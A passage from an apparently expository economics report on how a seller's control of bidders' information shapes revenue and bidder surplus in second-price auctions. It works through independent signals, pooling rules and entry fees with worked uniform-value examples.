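Suppose bidders 1 and 2 each bid a positive amount with probability 0.5. With independent signals, both do so in a quarter of sales, and the price is then positive. Any two positive probabilities lead to a positive price in some sales, so revenue can be zero only if at most one bidder ever bids a positive amount. If that is bidder 1, she wins whenever she bids a positive amount, and in the remaining sales everyone bids zero and a random draw picks the winner. Some sales then go to a bidder with a lower value than her rival's, so the outcome is inefficient.

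Correlated signals avoid the problem because they can give one bidder a zero exactly when the other gets a positive number. Common values also avoid it. Any winner is efficient when the object is worth the same to everyone, so one bidder can always bid high while the others always bid zero.

### When the bidders can come close

Theorem 4.1 concerns revenue of exactly zero. In the running example, one attempt to get around it with tiny bids fails because the bids are not an equilibrium. Bidder 2 would always bid 0.001, while bidder 1 would learn only whether she has the higher value and bid 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. The object would always go to the bidder with the higher value, and revenue would be 0.0005. But when bidder 1 learns that she has the lower value, the object is still worth 1/3 to her on average, so she would rather win it for 0.001 than bid 0.

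Any scheme that brings revenue close to zero must deal with losers who would like to win. Liu and colleagues show in Proposition 4.2 that independent signals can bring bidder surplus arbitrarily close to W in an efficient equilibrium if and only if, in every possible combination of values, either all bidders have the same value or at most one has a positive value.

The proof that nothing else works makes the objection to tiny bids quantitative by putting a lower bound on revenue. Let ω be the probability of a combination of values in which bidder i has a positive value y and someone else has a higher one. Bidder i must lose in this case. If she raised all her low bids to some level that her rivals seldom exceed, she would win in at least half of those cases, which is worth yω/2 to her, and the extra cost would be at most the level itself. For this not to be profitable, the level must be at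 least yω/2. So some rival must bid at least that much with probability at least ω/(2N). By the same argument applied to that rival, another bidder also bids that much reasonably often. Their signals are independent, so both sometimes bid that much in the same sale, and revenue is at least yω³/(8N²).

With independent private values, very few distributions pass the test. Unless values are constant, there must be exactly two bidders, and each value must be either zero or one fixed positive number (own calculation). Other distributions fail because two bidders could have different positive values in the same sale or, with three bidders, two could want the object while the third does not.

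Suppose two bidders each have a value of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that W is 3/4. Liu and colleagues tell bidder 1 her value and send bidder 2 a random number between 0 and a small ε. If bidder 1's value is 1, she wins and pays at most ε, which is efficient because nobody can value the object more. Bidder 2 has no reason to outbid her in this case, since she would pay 1 for an object worth at most 1. If bidder 1's value is 0, bidder 2 wins for free. Revenue is ε/4, bidder 1 gets almost 1/2, and bidder 2 gets 1/4. Under full information each bidder gets 1/4 (own calculation), so bidder 1's gain comes from the seller.

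With more bidders, Liu and colleagues arrange them in a hierarchy. Suppose exactly one of three bidders values the object at 1, each with equal probability, and the others value it at 0:

| Who values the object | Bidder 1's signal | Bidder 2's signal | Bidder 3's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| bidder 1 | 1 | 0.02 or 0, by coin toss | 0.01 |
| bidder 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| bidder 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

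The right bidder always wins, and the price is never above 0.02. Bidder 2's signal is 0.02 half the time whether bidder 1's signal is 1 or 0, so the signals are independent. Losers value the object at nothing and are happy to lose. (The numbers are an own calculation.)

For distributions that pass the test, every efficient division is achievable except the one that gives the bidders exactly W (Theorem 5.1). The two-bidder example with values 0 and 1 shows how. Bidder 2 always bids some amount s, and the seller's signal makes bidder 1 bid either 1 or just under s, so the price is about s whoever wins. If only one bidder values the object, she wins. If the values are equal, either may win, and the seller can choose how often each does.

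- If bidder 1 wins nearly all the ties, the object is worth about 2/3 to her when she wins and almost nothing when she loses. Any s between those amounts gives an equilibrium.
- If each bidder wins half the ties, the object is worth 3/4 on average to the winner and 1/4 to the loser, so s can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4.

Together these cover every revenue from just above zero to W (own calculation).

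For most distributions, though, Proposition 4.2 gives only a weak limit on how much the bidders can get. Suppose two values are drawn from 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. Then W is 0.722, bidders get 0.444 under full information, and the proof shows only that revenue is at least 0.00002 (own calculation). This excludes the corner and points very close to it, but leaves open whether the bidders can get even slightly more than 0.444. Theorem 5.2, which produced the threshold rule, covers outcomes only up to full information and doesn't show that the frontier has to end there.

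### Deterring the loser while keeping the price low

Under full information, the losing bidder bids her value, and that sets the price. In equilibrium she could bid less, provided the winner's bid is high enough that she doesn't want to beat it. Bidders would therefore do very well if winning bids were high and losing bids low. But with independent signals, the seller cannot simply give one bidder a high number and the other a low one.

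Even a simple scheme gives buyers more than full information does in the running example (own calculation). The seller tells bidder 1 whether she has the higher value and tells bidder 2 nothing. Bidder 1 bids 1 if her value is higher and 0 if it is lower. Bidder 2 always bids 1/3. This is the failed scheme from above with 0.001 replaced by 1/3, the lowest bid that stops bidder 1 from wanting to win when she has the lower value.

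When bidder 1 has the higher value, she wins and pays 1/3 for an object worth 2/3 to her on average. Bidder 2 would have to pay 1 to win in this case, and the object is worth only 1/3 to her on average, so she prefers to lose. When bidder 2 has the higher value, she gets the object for free. The outcome is efficient, and the signals are independent because bidder 2's signal never varies. Revenue is 1/6, and total bidder surplus is 1/2, compared with 1/3 under full information. Bidder 1's surplus is 1/6, the same as under full information, and bidder 2's doubles to 1/3.

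### Telling the winner what the loser's value is

A symmetric scheme gives buyers even more. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2018), which compares how much revenue different auctions can guarantee, describes the scheme for two bidders with uniform values. Let x be the lower of the two values. The bidder with the higher value receives the signal x, and the bidder with the lower value receives a random number below x.

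The random number has to come from the right distribution. The lower value is at most s with probability 2s − s². Let H be the square root of this,

H(s) = √(2s − s²),

and draw the loser's signal from H, cut off at x. If the values are 0.8 and 0.5, bidder 1 receives 0.5 and bidder 2 receives a number between 0 and 0.5 that averages about 0.145. Bidder 1 wins and pays that number. Under full information she would have paid 0.5.

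To check that the signals are independent, we can compare them with two independent draws from H. Both draws are at most s with probability H(s)² = 2s − s², so the larger draw has the same distribution as the lower value. Given the larger draw, the smaller one follows H cut off at that point, which is how the seller draws the smaller signal. Each bidder is equally likely to receive the larger signal, as with the rank signals, so the two signals are independent draws from H.

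If both bidders bid their signals, the one with the higher value wins. Consider a bidder who receives 0.4 (own calculation):

| Rival's signal | Result of bidding 0.4 | Average worth of the object to her | Price if she won | Average gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | wins | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | wins | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | loses | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | loses | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

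When she wins, the lower value is 0.4, so her value is between 0.4 and 1 and averages 0.7. She would not want to bid less and lose such a sale. When she loses, her rival's signal equals her own value, so she would have to pay exactly that value to win and would gain nothing by raising her bid.

Her value averages about 0.68 over all the signals her rival might have, but she bids 0.4. Under the extraction signals, a bidder with an expected value of 0.55 bid 0.8. Both bids make sense because of what a bidder learns from winning.

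Revenue is the expected value of the smaller of two draws from H. Both draws exceed s with probability (1 − H(s))², so

R = ∫₀¹ (1 − H(s))² ds = ∫₀¹ (1 − 2√(2s − s²) + 2s − s²) ds.

The square root traces a quarter of a circle of radius 1, with area π/4. Hence R = c, where c = 1 − π/2 + 2/3 = 5/3 − π/2, or about 0.096. The bidders get the rest of W, π/2 − 1 or about 0.571 (own calculation), which is 86% of W, compared with half under full information.

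This is consistent with Myerson's result that the rule for who gets the object fixes each bidder's expected gain, up to a constant. His argument applies to bidders who know their own values. The bidders here know less about their values, and as a group they do better because of it.

A bidder would gain nothing by secretly learning her value, as long as her rival bid by the rule. If she is going to win, her value is at least x and the price is below x. If she is going to lose, she would have to pay exactly her value to win. Even if all the values and signals became public after the sale, neither bidder would wish that she had bid differently (own calculation). Under the extraction signals, by contrast, the winner was equally likely to pay more or less than her value.

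### Other bids with the same signals

With these signals, the object is worth on average (1 + x)/2 to the winner and x to the loser, so the winning bid can lie anywhere between these two amounts. Bergemann and colleagues point out that bidding s and bidding (1 + s)/2 are both equilibria.

So are the bids in between. Let a be a number from 0 to 1, and let a bidder with signal s bid s + a(1 − s)/2. The winning bid is then

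T = x + a(1 − x)/2.

A loser would have to pay T to win an object whose value to her, x, is at most T. The winner pays less than T for an object worth (1 + x)/2 on average, which is at least T, so neither wants to change her bid. The seller can send these bids instead of s to fit the convention that bidders bid the numbers they receive. The loser's new signal still follows the square root of T's distribution function, truncated at T.

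Since the formula shifts and shrinks all bids in the same way, revenue is a/2 + (1 − a/2)c (own calculation):

| a | Revenue | Bidder surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| 0.25 | 0.209 | 0.458 |
| 0.525 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.548 | 0.119 |

As *a* falls from 0.525 to 0, bidder surplus rises continuously from 1/3 to 0.571. Independent signals can therefore achieve every efficient division of the surplus, from full extraction by the seller to a bidder surplus of 0.571.

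For any positive a, the equilibrium is strict because a lower bid would miss some profitable purchases and a higher one would sometimes win at a loss. At a = 0, bidders are indifferent between their bids and all higher ones, so the equilibrium that gives them their best outcome is not strict, but strict equilibria can come arbitrarily close to that outcome (own calculation).

The table should worry a seller because revenue varies almost sixfold depending on how the bidders expect each other to bid, even though the facts about their values and the way those facts are conveyed stay the same. By sending the rescaled numbers, the seller in effect suggests an equilibrium, but the model doesn't require the bidders to play it.

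### The same signals in a first-price auction

These signals first appeared in Bergemann and colleagues' study of a different auction, the first-price auction. They looked for the lowest winning bids that any information structure could produce, including those with correlated signals. In the structure that achieves the minimum, the highest signal equals the average of all the values except the highest, and the bidder with the highest value receives it. The signals are independent draws from the N-th root of that average's distribution function. With two bidders, the average is the lower value, so these are the signals described above.

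In the first-price auction, each bidder bids what she expects the highest rival signal to be, given that it is below her own. With values of 0.8 and 0.5, bidder 1 receives a signal of 0.5 and bids about 0.145. In the second-price auction, she pays her rival's signal, which is the same amount on average.

Bergemann and colleagues give the lowest possible revenue in the first-price auction as the expected second-highest of these draws. For two uniform bidders this is 5/3 − π/2 (own calculation), which equals the c found above. So bidders in a first-price auction can also get at most 0.571, whatever signals they receive.

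The number plays a different role in the two auctions, however. In a first-price auction, the winning bid is the price, and if it is too low, rivals will want to beat it. Bergemann and colleagues turn this into a general bound by considering a bidder who picks some amount b and bids b whenever she would have bid less. The bound also holds for correlated signals, so bidders lose nothing if their signals have to be independent. In a second-price auction, the winning bid can be high while the price is zero, which allows correlated signals to give the bidders all of W. Requiring independence therefore lowers the bidders' best payoff only in the second-price auction. According to Liu and colleagues, the bidders' best outcome there requires coordination across bidders that independence rules out.

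With common values, the comparison is reversed. When two bidders share a value that is uniform on [0,1], Bergemann and colleagues show that first-price revenue is at least 1/6. In the second-price auction, bidder 1 can always bid 1 and bidder 2 can always bid 0, so revenue is zero. The outcome is efficient because both bidders value the object equally.

The construction for more than two bidders also works in the second-price auction. A losing bidder's value equals, on average, the highest signal, which is what she would have to pay to win, so she has no reason to bid more. The price is below the highest signal, which is an average of values that are all at most the second-highest value, so the winner always pays less than she would under full information. For any continuous F and any number of bidders, some efficient outcome is therefore better for the bidders than full information (own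 calculation).

The improvement can be large when there are many bidders. With N uniform values, the average of all values except the highest has mean N/(2(N + 1)), which is half of W. Revenue is lower than that, so the bidders keep more than half of W for any N. With ten bidders they get more than 5/11, compared with 1/11 under full information (own calculation). Competition normally gives the seller most of the gains in a large auction, but it doesn't here because nearly everyone bids far below her expected value.

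### How low can revenue go with independent signals?

In the running example, the trick of raising all low bids to a common level b also shows that no scheme can do better than c if both bidders' signals have the same continuous distribution. The following argument is this report's own calculation.

Let H now be any such distribution, let T be the higher signal, and suppose each bidder bids her signal. If a bidder raises all her bids below b to b, the result changes only when her rival's signal is above hers and at most b. She then wins and pays T. In an efficient equilibrium her value in those sales is the lower one, x. Neither bidder may gain from this on average. Adding their two conditions gives

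E[x; T ≤ b] ≤ E[T; T ≤ b] for every b,

where each side counts only sales in which the winning bid is at most b. Winning bids must therefore be at least as high on average as the losers' values, and this must hold among the lowest winning bids as well as overall.

To compare the two distributions, rank all sales by winning bid and let q(u) be the bid at fraction u of the way up. Let g(u) be the corresponding point in the ranking of lower values, which for uniform values is 1 − √(1 − u). The sales with the lowest winning bids cannot have lower values of x, on average, than the same number of sales with the lowest x. Hence

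∫₀ᵖ q(u) du ≥ ∫₀ᵖ g(u) du for every p between 0 and 1.

So far this restricts only the winning bids, and revenue depends on the losing ones. Independence provides the link. A signal s wins with probability H(s) and loses with probability 1 − H(s), so losing bids are winning bids reweighted by 1/H(s) − 1. The winning bid is at most s with probability H(s)², so at the point u in the ranking, H is √u. Expected revenue is therefore

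R = ∫₀¹ q(u) (1/√u − 1) du.

The weight falls steadily from the lowest bids to zero at the top, so R is a positively weighted sum of the integrals from 0 to p in the previous inequality. Replacing q by g cannot raise any of these integrals, and the formula gives 5/3 − π/2 when q = g. Revenue is therefore at least c.

Allowing inefficient outcomes doesn't help the bidders, as long as their signals have the same continuous distribution. If the bidder with the highest value sometimes loses, the loser's value is sometimes more than x. This makes losers harder to deter, and the bound on revenue still holds. Total surplus is then less than W, so bidder surplus stays below 0.571.

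Buyers might still gain if the two bidders' signals have different distributions. This does help when values are 0 or 1 with equal probability. By the same formula, identically distributed signals then leave the seller at least (1 − √3/2)², or about 0.018, while the asymmetric scheme of Liu and colleagues brings revenue as close to zero as desired. But that scheme relies on frequent ties between values, which don't occur with uniform values. In the running example, informing only one bidder gave the seller 1/6, which is more than c.

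A cruder version of the argument limits what any pair of independent signals could achieve in the running example (own calculation). In an efficient equilibrium each bidder wins half the time, and the no-gain condition holds separately for the sales that each of them wins. Rank bidder i's wins by her bid, and let hᵢ(u) be the probability that her signal is no higher than the bid at fraction u of that ranking. Reweighting winning bids as before, and integrating by parts, gives

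R ≥ 5/3 − ∫₀¹ (h₁(u) + h₂(u)) / (2√(1 − u)) du.

With identical distributions, both h₁ and h₂ equal √u, the integral is π/2, and the bound is c again. Otherwise there are two limits on how large h₁ and h₂ can be:

- Bidder i wins with a bid above the one at u with probability (1 − u)/2, so her signal is above it at least that often. Hence hᵢ is at most (1 + u)/2.
- The product h₁h₂ is the probability that both signals are at or below their respective marks. One of the bidders then wins with a bid no higher than her mark, and each does so with probability u/2, so h₁h₂ is at most u.

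Under these limits, the sum h₁ + h₂ is at most (1 + u)/2 + 2u/(1 + u). The integral is then at most about 1.587, so revenue is at least 0.080. Actual signals may not reach this bound, because the argument treats each u separately. It is unsettled whether unequal signals can give bidders more than the symmetric scheme does, but the most that two bidders with uniform values can get together from independent signals in an efficient equilibrium is between 0.571 and 0.587.

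## What if each signal may depend only on the bidder's own value?

So far, the seller has moved along the efficient frontier by comparing the bidders' values before sending any signals. Bergemann and colleagues study a narrower class called own-value signals, where each bidder's signal may depend only on that bidder's value. To earn more revenue than under full information, a seller limited to these signals must sometimes let a bidder with a lower value win.

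### Why hiding information misallocates the object

Signals that depend only on a bidder's own value cannot leave her unsure of that value and still ensure that the bidder with the highest value wins, as the extraction signals did. Suppose that bidder 1 might make the same bid, b, whether her value is 0.4 or 0.6, and that bidder 2's value is 0.5. Bidder 2 should win if bidder 1's value is 0.4 and lose if it is 0.6. But bidder 2's signal cannot depend on bidder 1's value, so she bids the same way in both cases. Even if she also bids b, a coin toss picks the wrong winner half the time.

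When F is continuous, the outcome is therefore efficient only if every bid identifies the bidder's value, so bidders must know their values. In the running example, the full-information outcome (1/3, 1/3) is the only point on the efficient frontier that is achievable with own-value signals (own calculation).

### With two bidders, silence pays best

With own-value signals, each bidder bids her expected value. In the running example, this averages 1/2 whatever the seller reveals, so the higher and lower bids together average 1. Bidder surplus B is the average gap between them, and revenue is the average lower bid. Hence

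R = 1/2 − B/2.

Every own-value structure for two bidders satisfies this equation, even if the seller treats them differently (own calculation). Three cases from earlier sections illustrate it:

| What each bidder learns | Revenue | Bidder surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| her value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| whether her value is above 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Revenue is highest when the seller reveals nothing. Each unit of revenue the seller gains lowers the bidders' surplus by two units: one goes to the seller, and the other is lost because the object goes more often to a bidder who doesn't value it most.

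The threshold rule with t = 0.707 also gives the seller 1/2, but it leaves the bidders 1/6 because the outcome is efficient. Restricting each signal to the bidder's own value therefore wastes 1/6 at this revenue. It also prevents the seller from collecting the full 2/3, which broader independent signals allow.

Bergemann and colleagues credit the two-bidder result to Board's *Revealing information in auctions* (2009). They summarise Board's argument as a trade-off in which disclosure improves the allocation but weakens competition.

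### What a third bidder changes

With three uniform bidders, the seller earns 1/2 by revealing everything and also 1/2 by revealing nothing. Partial disclosure can do better. Suppose that bidders with values between a and b learn only that their value is in this range, while everyone else learns her value exactly. Bidders in the pool all bid its midpoint. Let d = b − a be its length. Compared with full information, pooling has the following average effects (own calculation):

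| Bidders in the pool | Third bidder | Probability | Change in price | Change in winner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | below the pool | 3ad² | +d/6 | −d/6 |
| two | above the pool | 3(1 − b)d² | −d/6 | 0 |
| three | – | d³ | 0 | −d/4 |

If the third bidder's value is below the pool, the price under full information is the lower of the two pooled values, and pooling raises it to the midpoint. If her value is above the pool, the price is the higher of the two, and pooling lowers it. With fewer than two bidders in the pool, pooling doesn't change the price on average.

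Adding up the price effects gives a change in revenue of

(a + b − 1)d³/2.

Pooling therefore raises revenue when the pool's midpoint is above 1/2. If the pool runs from q to 1, the gain is q(1 − q)³/2, which is largest at q = 1/4. Revenue is then 283/512, or about 0.553, which Tian also reports. Bidder surplus falls from 0.25 to about 0.065, and total surplus falls from 0.75 to about 0.618. An efficient outcome with the same revenue would leave the bidders about 0.197 (own calculation).

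### The rule for any number of bidders

Bergemann and colleagues show that the best policy has the same form for every continuous distribution. A value's quantile is the fraction of values below it. By their Theorem 1, the seller should tell each bidder their exact value if its quantile is below a critical quantile q*, and otherwise tell them only that it is above q*. The critical quantile depends on the number of bidders N but not on the distribution F. It is 0 for two bidders and 1/4 for three, and it approaches 1 as N grows.

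The theorem compares only symmetric policies, which apply the same rule to every bidder. Bergemann and colleagues note that the best policy is known to be symmetric for two and three bidders, but they have no general result for more than three.

The seller gains more from hiding high values than low ones. A bidder with a high value usually faces weak competition and expects to win at a price well below her value, so her information rent is large. A bidder with a low value wins only when the others' values are low too. The price is then close to her own value, so hiding her value would save the seller little.

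### Revenue as a weighted average of bids

The proof depends on a change of variables. If G is the distribution of bids, revenue depends on G in a complicated way because the chance that a bid is second-highest involves powers of G. Bergemann and colleagues instead write revenue in terms of G⁻¹(q), the bid at quantile q. The second-highest of N independent bids has a quantile of at most q with probability

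S(q) = N qᴺ⁻¹(1 − q) + qᴺ,

whatever the bids are. Revenue is therefore

R = ∫₀¹ S′(q) G⁻¹(q) dq, where S′(q) = N(N − 1)qᴺ⁻²(1 − q).

This is a weighted average of the bids. The weight S′(q) is the likelihood that the bid at quantile q sets the price, and the seller cannot change it. Information affects only the bids G⁻¹(q). The seller can replace the values in any range with their average, or more generally choose any distribution of expected values that is a mean-preserving contraction of F.

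With two bidders, the weight is 2(1 − q), which falls as q rises. Low bids therefore count most, and the seller gains by averaging low values with high ones. With three bidders, the weight is 6q(1 − q), which rises until q = 1/2 and then falls. In general, the weight peaks at q = (N − 2)/(N − 1). Sorokin (2026), in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, uses this peak to separate two effects: spreading bids out raises revenue below the peak, where higher bids get more weight, and pooling raises revenue above it, where lower bids get more weight.

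### Where the pool should stop

The best pool reaches below the peak. To see how far, suppose the pool covers every quantile above q. Let v be the value at its lower edge and m the average value inside it, and consider lowering the edge by a small amount dq. Bergemann and colleagues identify two effects:

1. With probability S′(q) dq, the second-highest bid was just below the pool and is now part of it. The price rises from v to m.
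2. With probability 1 − S(q), the second-highest bid was already in the pool. The newcomers lower the pool's average, and with it the price, by (m − v) dq/(1 − q).

The seller should stop where the two effects balance. Both are proportional to m − v, which cancels and leaves

S′(q)(1 − q) = 1 − S(q).

This cancellation explains why F does not matter. If high values are far above the rest, adding a lower value to the pool raises that bidder's bid a lot, but it also lowers the pool's average value a lot. By contrast, an optimal reserve price depends on F but not on N.

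For two bidders, the left-hand side is 2(1 − q)² and the right-hand side is (1 − q)². The gain is always twice the loss, so the pool should include everyone. For three bidders, dividing both sides by (1 − q)² gives 6q = 1 + 2q, so q = 1/4 (own calculation).

The marginal argument identifies the best single pool at the top, but it does not rule out a better policy of another kind. For that, Bergemann and colleagues use a general theorem by Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack. An example with three bidders illustrates the idea (own calculation). The weight at q = 1/4 is 1.125, which is also the average weight above that point. Suppose we replace every weight above 1/4 with 1.125. This shifts weight from the middle to the top, where bids are at least as high, so no policy's weighted average falls. The new weights never decrease with q, so full disclosure is a best policy under them. Pooling the values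 above 1/4 does equally well, because the weights there are all the same. Everyone in the pool makes the same bid, so the new weights give this policy exactly its true revenue, and no other policy can therefore earn more.

### A check with only two possible values

For comparison, the seller in Ganuza's *Ignorance Promotes Competition* (2004) releases a public signal about the object's characteristics, which bidders combine with their private tastes. In a simple introductory example, each bidder has a high or low value with equal probability, and the seller reveals either everything or nothing. The seller prefers to reveal nothing with two bidders, is indifferent with three, and prefers to reveal everything with four or more.

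Suppose there are three bidders, and each value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The seller earns 1/2 whether bidders learn their exact values or learn nothing. Tian calculates that the pooling rule earns 9/16. The critical quantile of 1/4 falls in the middle of the zeros, so the seller tells half of the bidders with value 0 the truth and puts everyone else in a pool with an expected value of 2/3.

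With five or more bidders, the critical quantile is above 1/2, so the pool contains only bidders with value 1. Pooled bidders therefore still know their values, and the rule amounts to full disclosure (own calculation).

### About two bidders at the top

As N grows, the pool covers a smaller share of values, but the expected number of bidders in it, N(1 − q*), changes little. Bergemann and colleagues find that this number is 2 for two bidders and 2.25 for three, and then declines towards about 1.793. For uniform values, the rule works out as follows (own calculation for the intermediate cases and revenue):

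| Bidders | Critical quantile | Expected number in the pool | Revenue, full information | Revenue, best pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.500 | 0.553 |
| 5 | 0.584 | 2.08 | 0.667 | 0.686 |
| 10 | 0.807 | 1.93 | 0.818 | 0.825 |

The pool raises the price most reliably when it contains two bidders. They then bid the same amount, so the winner earns no rent on average. A larger pool would contain two bidders more often, but it would lower the pooled bid and misallocate the object more. With three bidders, at least two are in the best pool in 84% of sales. As N grows without limit, this share falls to about 54% (own calculation).

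The revenue gain shrinks quickly in the table because competition already gives the seller most of the surplus. The gain can be larger under other distributions. Suppose two bidders each have a value of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Expected revenue is 0.0001 with full information and 0.01 with no information, a hundred times as much (own calculation). Bergemann and colleagues note that this ratio has no upper limit, and that with many bidders the gains remain substantial only if F has fat tails, meaning that extremely high values are relatively common.

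Ganuza and Penalva (2010) had already found a similar link between competition and disclosure in *Signal Orderings Based on Dispersion and the Supply of Private Information*. They ranked signals by precision, with more precise signals spreading the bidders' expected values further apart. More precision makes the allocation more efficient, but the seller provides less of it than efficiency requires. Under a stricter definition of precision, when information is costly to supply, both the efficient level and the seller's preferred level rise with the number of bidders. Bergemann and colleagues let the seller choose any symmetric signals that each depend only on the bidder's own value, not just signals from a ranked list, so they can identify the values that should stay hidden.

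### What the bidders would choose

When there are at least three bidders, they also prefer some information to be withheld, but they would hide low values. By Corollary 2 of Bergemann and colleagues, the symmetric policy that maximises bidder surplus pools all values below the quantile (N − 2)/(N − 1) and reveals the rest. The weight S′(q) peaks at the same quantile.

With three uniform bidders, the rule pools values below 1/2. Two kinds of sales change (own calculation):

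- If one bidder is above 1/2 and two are below, the high bidder still wins, but the price falls from 1/3 to 1/4 on average. This happens with probability 3/8, so the bidders gain 1/32 overall.
- If all three are below 1/2, a random draw picks the winner. Her value averages 1/4 instead of 3/8, while the average price stays at 1/4. This happens with probability 1/8, so the bidders lose 1/64.

Bidder surplus therefore rises by 1/64, from 0.25 to about 0.266, while revenue falls from 0.5 to about 0.469. This gain is small compared with what broader signals allow. With three bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, independent signals that depend on how the bidders' values compare can raise bidder surplus above 0.375.

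We can find the cutoff for any N and F in the same way as the seller's (own calculation). Suppose that values below quantile q are pooled, let m now be the average in this lower pool, and let v be the value at its upper edge. Raising the edge by a small amount dq changes bidder surplus by

(v − m) N qᴺ⁻² [(N − 2) − (N − 1)q] dq.

The sign depends only on the last bracket, which is positive below (N − 2)/(N − 1) and negative above it. With two bidders this threshold is 0, so the bracket is negative everywhere above 0 and full information is best for the bidders. This agrees with the equation R = 1/2 − B/2, under which bidders do best when revenue is lowest.

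### The full range for five bidders

Bergemann and colleagues plot the attainable combinations of revenue and bidder surplus for five bidders with uniform values. Two curves join the no-information point to the full-information point and enclose everything that symmetric own-value signals can achieve. Policies that pool high values trace one curve, and policies that pool low values trace the other. The main points are (own calculation):

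| Policy | Revenue | Bidder surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| no information | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| pool above quantile 0.584 (best for seller) | 0.686 | 0.085 | 0.771 |
| full information | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| pool below quantile 0.75 (best for bidders) | 0.548 | 0.226 | 0.774 |

The efficient frontier, B + R = 0.833, touches this region only at the full-information point.

The region has a corner at the full-information point, so full disclosure is optimal for a range of objectives. If each unit of revenue is worth 1 and each unit of bidder surplus is worth k, Corollary 3 of Bergemann and colleagues implies that full disclosure is optimal when k is between 1/2 and 1 (own calculation for the translation into k). Pooling some high values is better when k is below 1/2, and pooling some low values is better when k is above 1. These limits are the same for every continuous F and every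 N of at least three.

Few real sellers maximise such a weighted sum. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* treats the designer as a metaphor. Varying the weights shows which combinations of revenue and surplus could arise under some information structure, regardless of who or what determines what bidders know.

### Why advertising is the leading example

In the advertising auctions that motivate Bergemann and colleagues, the value of a match depends on the visitor's characteristics, which the website knows, and on what the advertiser is looking for. Under the pooling rule, the website would tell an advertiser exactly how good a match is if it falls below the cutoff, but would describe every match above the cutoff only as a top match.

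This is a form of conflation, the practice of treating similar but distinct products as identical. Levin and Milgrom suggested in 2010 that conflation could help online advertising markets by attracting more bidders to each sale. The pooling rule specifies which matches to group together.

Two of the model's assumptions fit this application poorly. Bidders in the model start out knowing only F, but advertisers know their own preferences. Bergemann and colleagues respond that the website could ask advertisers for their preferences and then bid on their behalf. They cite algorithms that implement the pooling rule exactly or approximately while giving advertisers a reason to report truthfully. The model also requires values to be independent, which is doubtful when all the advertisers are bidding for the same visitor. For example, two companies that sell running shoes will probably both place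 a high value on a visitor who runs.

### Bidders who already know something, or can find out

Sorokin extends the rule to bidders who initially know which of several ranges contains their value. With two bidders, the seller should still reveal nothing more. With three bidders who initially know whether their value is in the top quarter, the seller should reveal values below the 3/8 quantile, pool those between the 3/8 and 3/4 quantiles, and tell bidders in the top quarter nothing more. The seller can no longer pool the highest values with moderate ones, so with uniform values revenue is about 0.509, compared with 0.553 when bidders start out uninformed (own calculation).

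The seller gains even less from pooling when bidders can investigate their own values. In Tian's example with three uniform bidders, a bidder can pay e²/100 to learn her value with probability e. Bidders outside the pool already know their values, but those in it have reason to pay, and what they learn undoes much of the pooling. The best single pool at the top now raises revenue by less than 0.003 over full disclosure, compared with 0.053 when bidders cannot investigate. Splitting the pool at 3/4, with its lower edge at 0.44, raises revenue by at least 0.00348. Bidders in each of the two smaller pools are less uncertain about their values, so they have less reason to pay to learn them.

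## What changes when the seller also chooses the auction rules?

So far the seller has run a plain second-price auction and controlled only what the bidders knew. A seller who also chooses the rules can raise revenue in simpler ways. Some of these keep the outcome efficient, but the best-known one, a reserve price, does not.

### Charging before the bidders learn anything

Suppose that our two bidders start out knowing only F. The seller charges each of them a fee f, then tells each her own value and runs the second-price auction. Each bidder expects to gain 1/6 from that auction, so she will pay any fee up to 1/6. The object still goes to the bidder with the higher value, and

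R = 1/3 + 2f, B = 1/3 − 2f.

As the fee f rises from 0 to 1/6, the outcome moves from full information to full extraction (own calculation). Liu and colleagues cover the same range with independent signals. For example, to collect expected revenue of 1/2, the seller can set f = 1/12 instead of using the threshold rule with t = 0.707.

*Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions and the Handicap Auction* (Eső and Szentes, 2007) uses the largest such fee as an introductory example. Eső and Szentes point out that Demsetz (1968) and Loeb and Magat (1979) had proposed the same method, selling all future profits in advance, for regulating natural monopolies.

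The fee gives bidders stronger incentives than the extraction signals, under which they would do just as well by bidding zero. With a fee slightly below 1/6, a bidder strictly prefers to enter whether or not her rival does, since without a rival she would pay nothing beyond the fee. Once she enters, bidding her value is weakly dominant (own calculation).

However, bidders must pay the fee before they learn their values, and the fee must be nonrefundable. A bidder with value v expects to gain v²/2 from the auction, which is less than the largest fee, 1/6, whenever v is below 0.577. More than half of all bidders charged this fee therefore regret paying it as soon as they learn their values. Losers also pay, which never happens when the seller uses only signals.

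Revenue is much lower if the seller charges the fee f after the bidders have learned their values. Bidders with low values then stay out. A bidder at the cutoff value c wins only if her rival stays out, which happens with probability c, and she then pays nothing beyond the fee. She is therefore indifferent between entering and staying out when c² = f. A fee of 1/6 keeps out everyone with a value below 0.408, and revenue is about 0.409 instead of 0.667. The best late fee is 1/4, which keeps out values below 1/2 and raises 5/12 (own calculation).

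### Myerson's reserve price

Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* implies that 5/12 is the most any auction can raise from two uniform bidders who know their values. The seller usually collects it by setting a reserve price r, the lowest price at which they will sell. If only one bid is above r, the winner pays r.

Raising r by a small amount dr has two effects (own calculation):

- With probability 2r(1 − r), exactly one value is above r, and the winner pays dr more.
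- With probability 2r dr, the higher value is just above r, and the seller loses a sale at price r.

The two effects balance when 2r(1 − r) = 2r², so the best reserve is 1/2.

Myerson's general rule uses the virtual value,

v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

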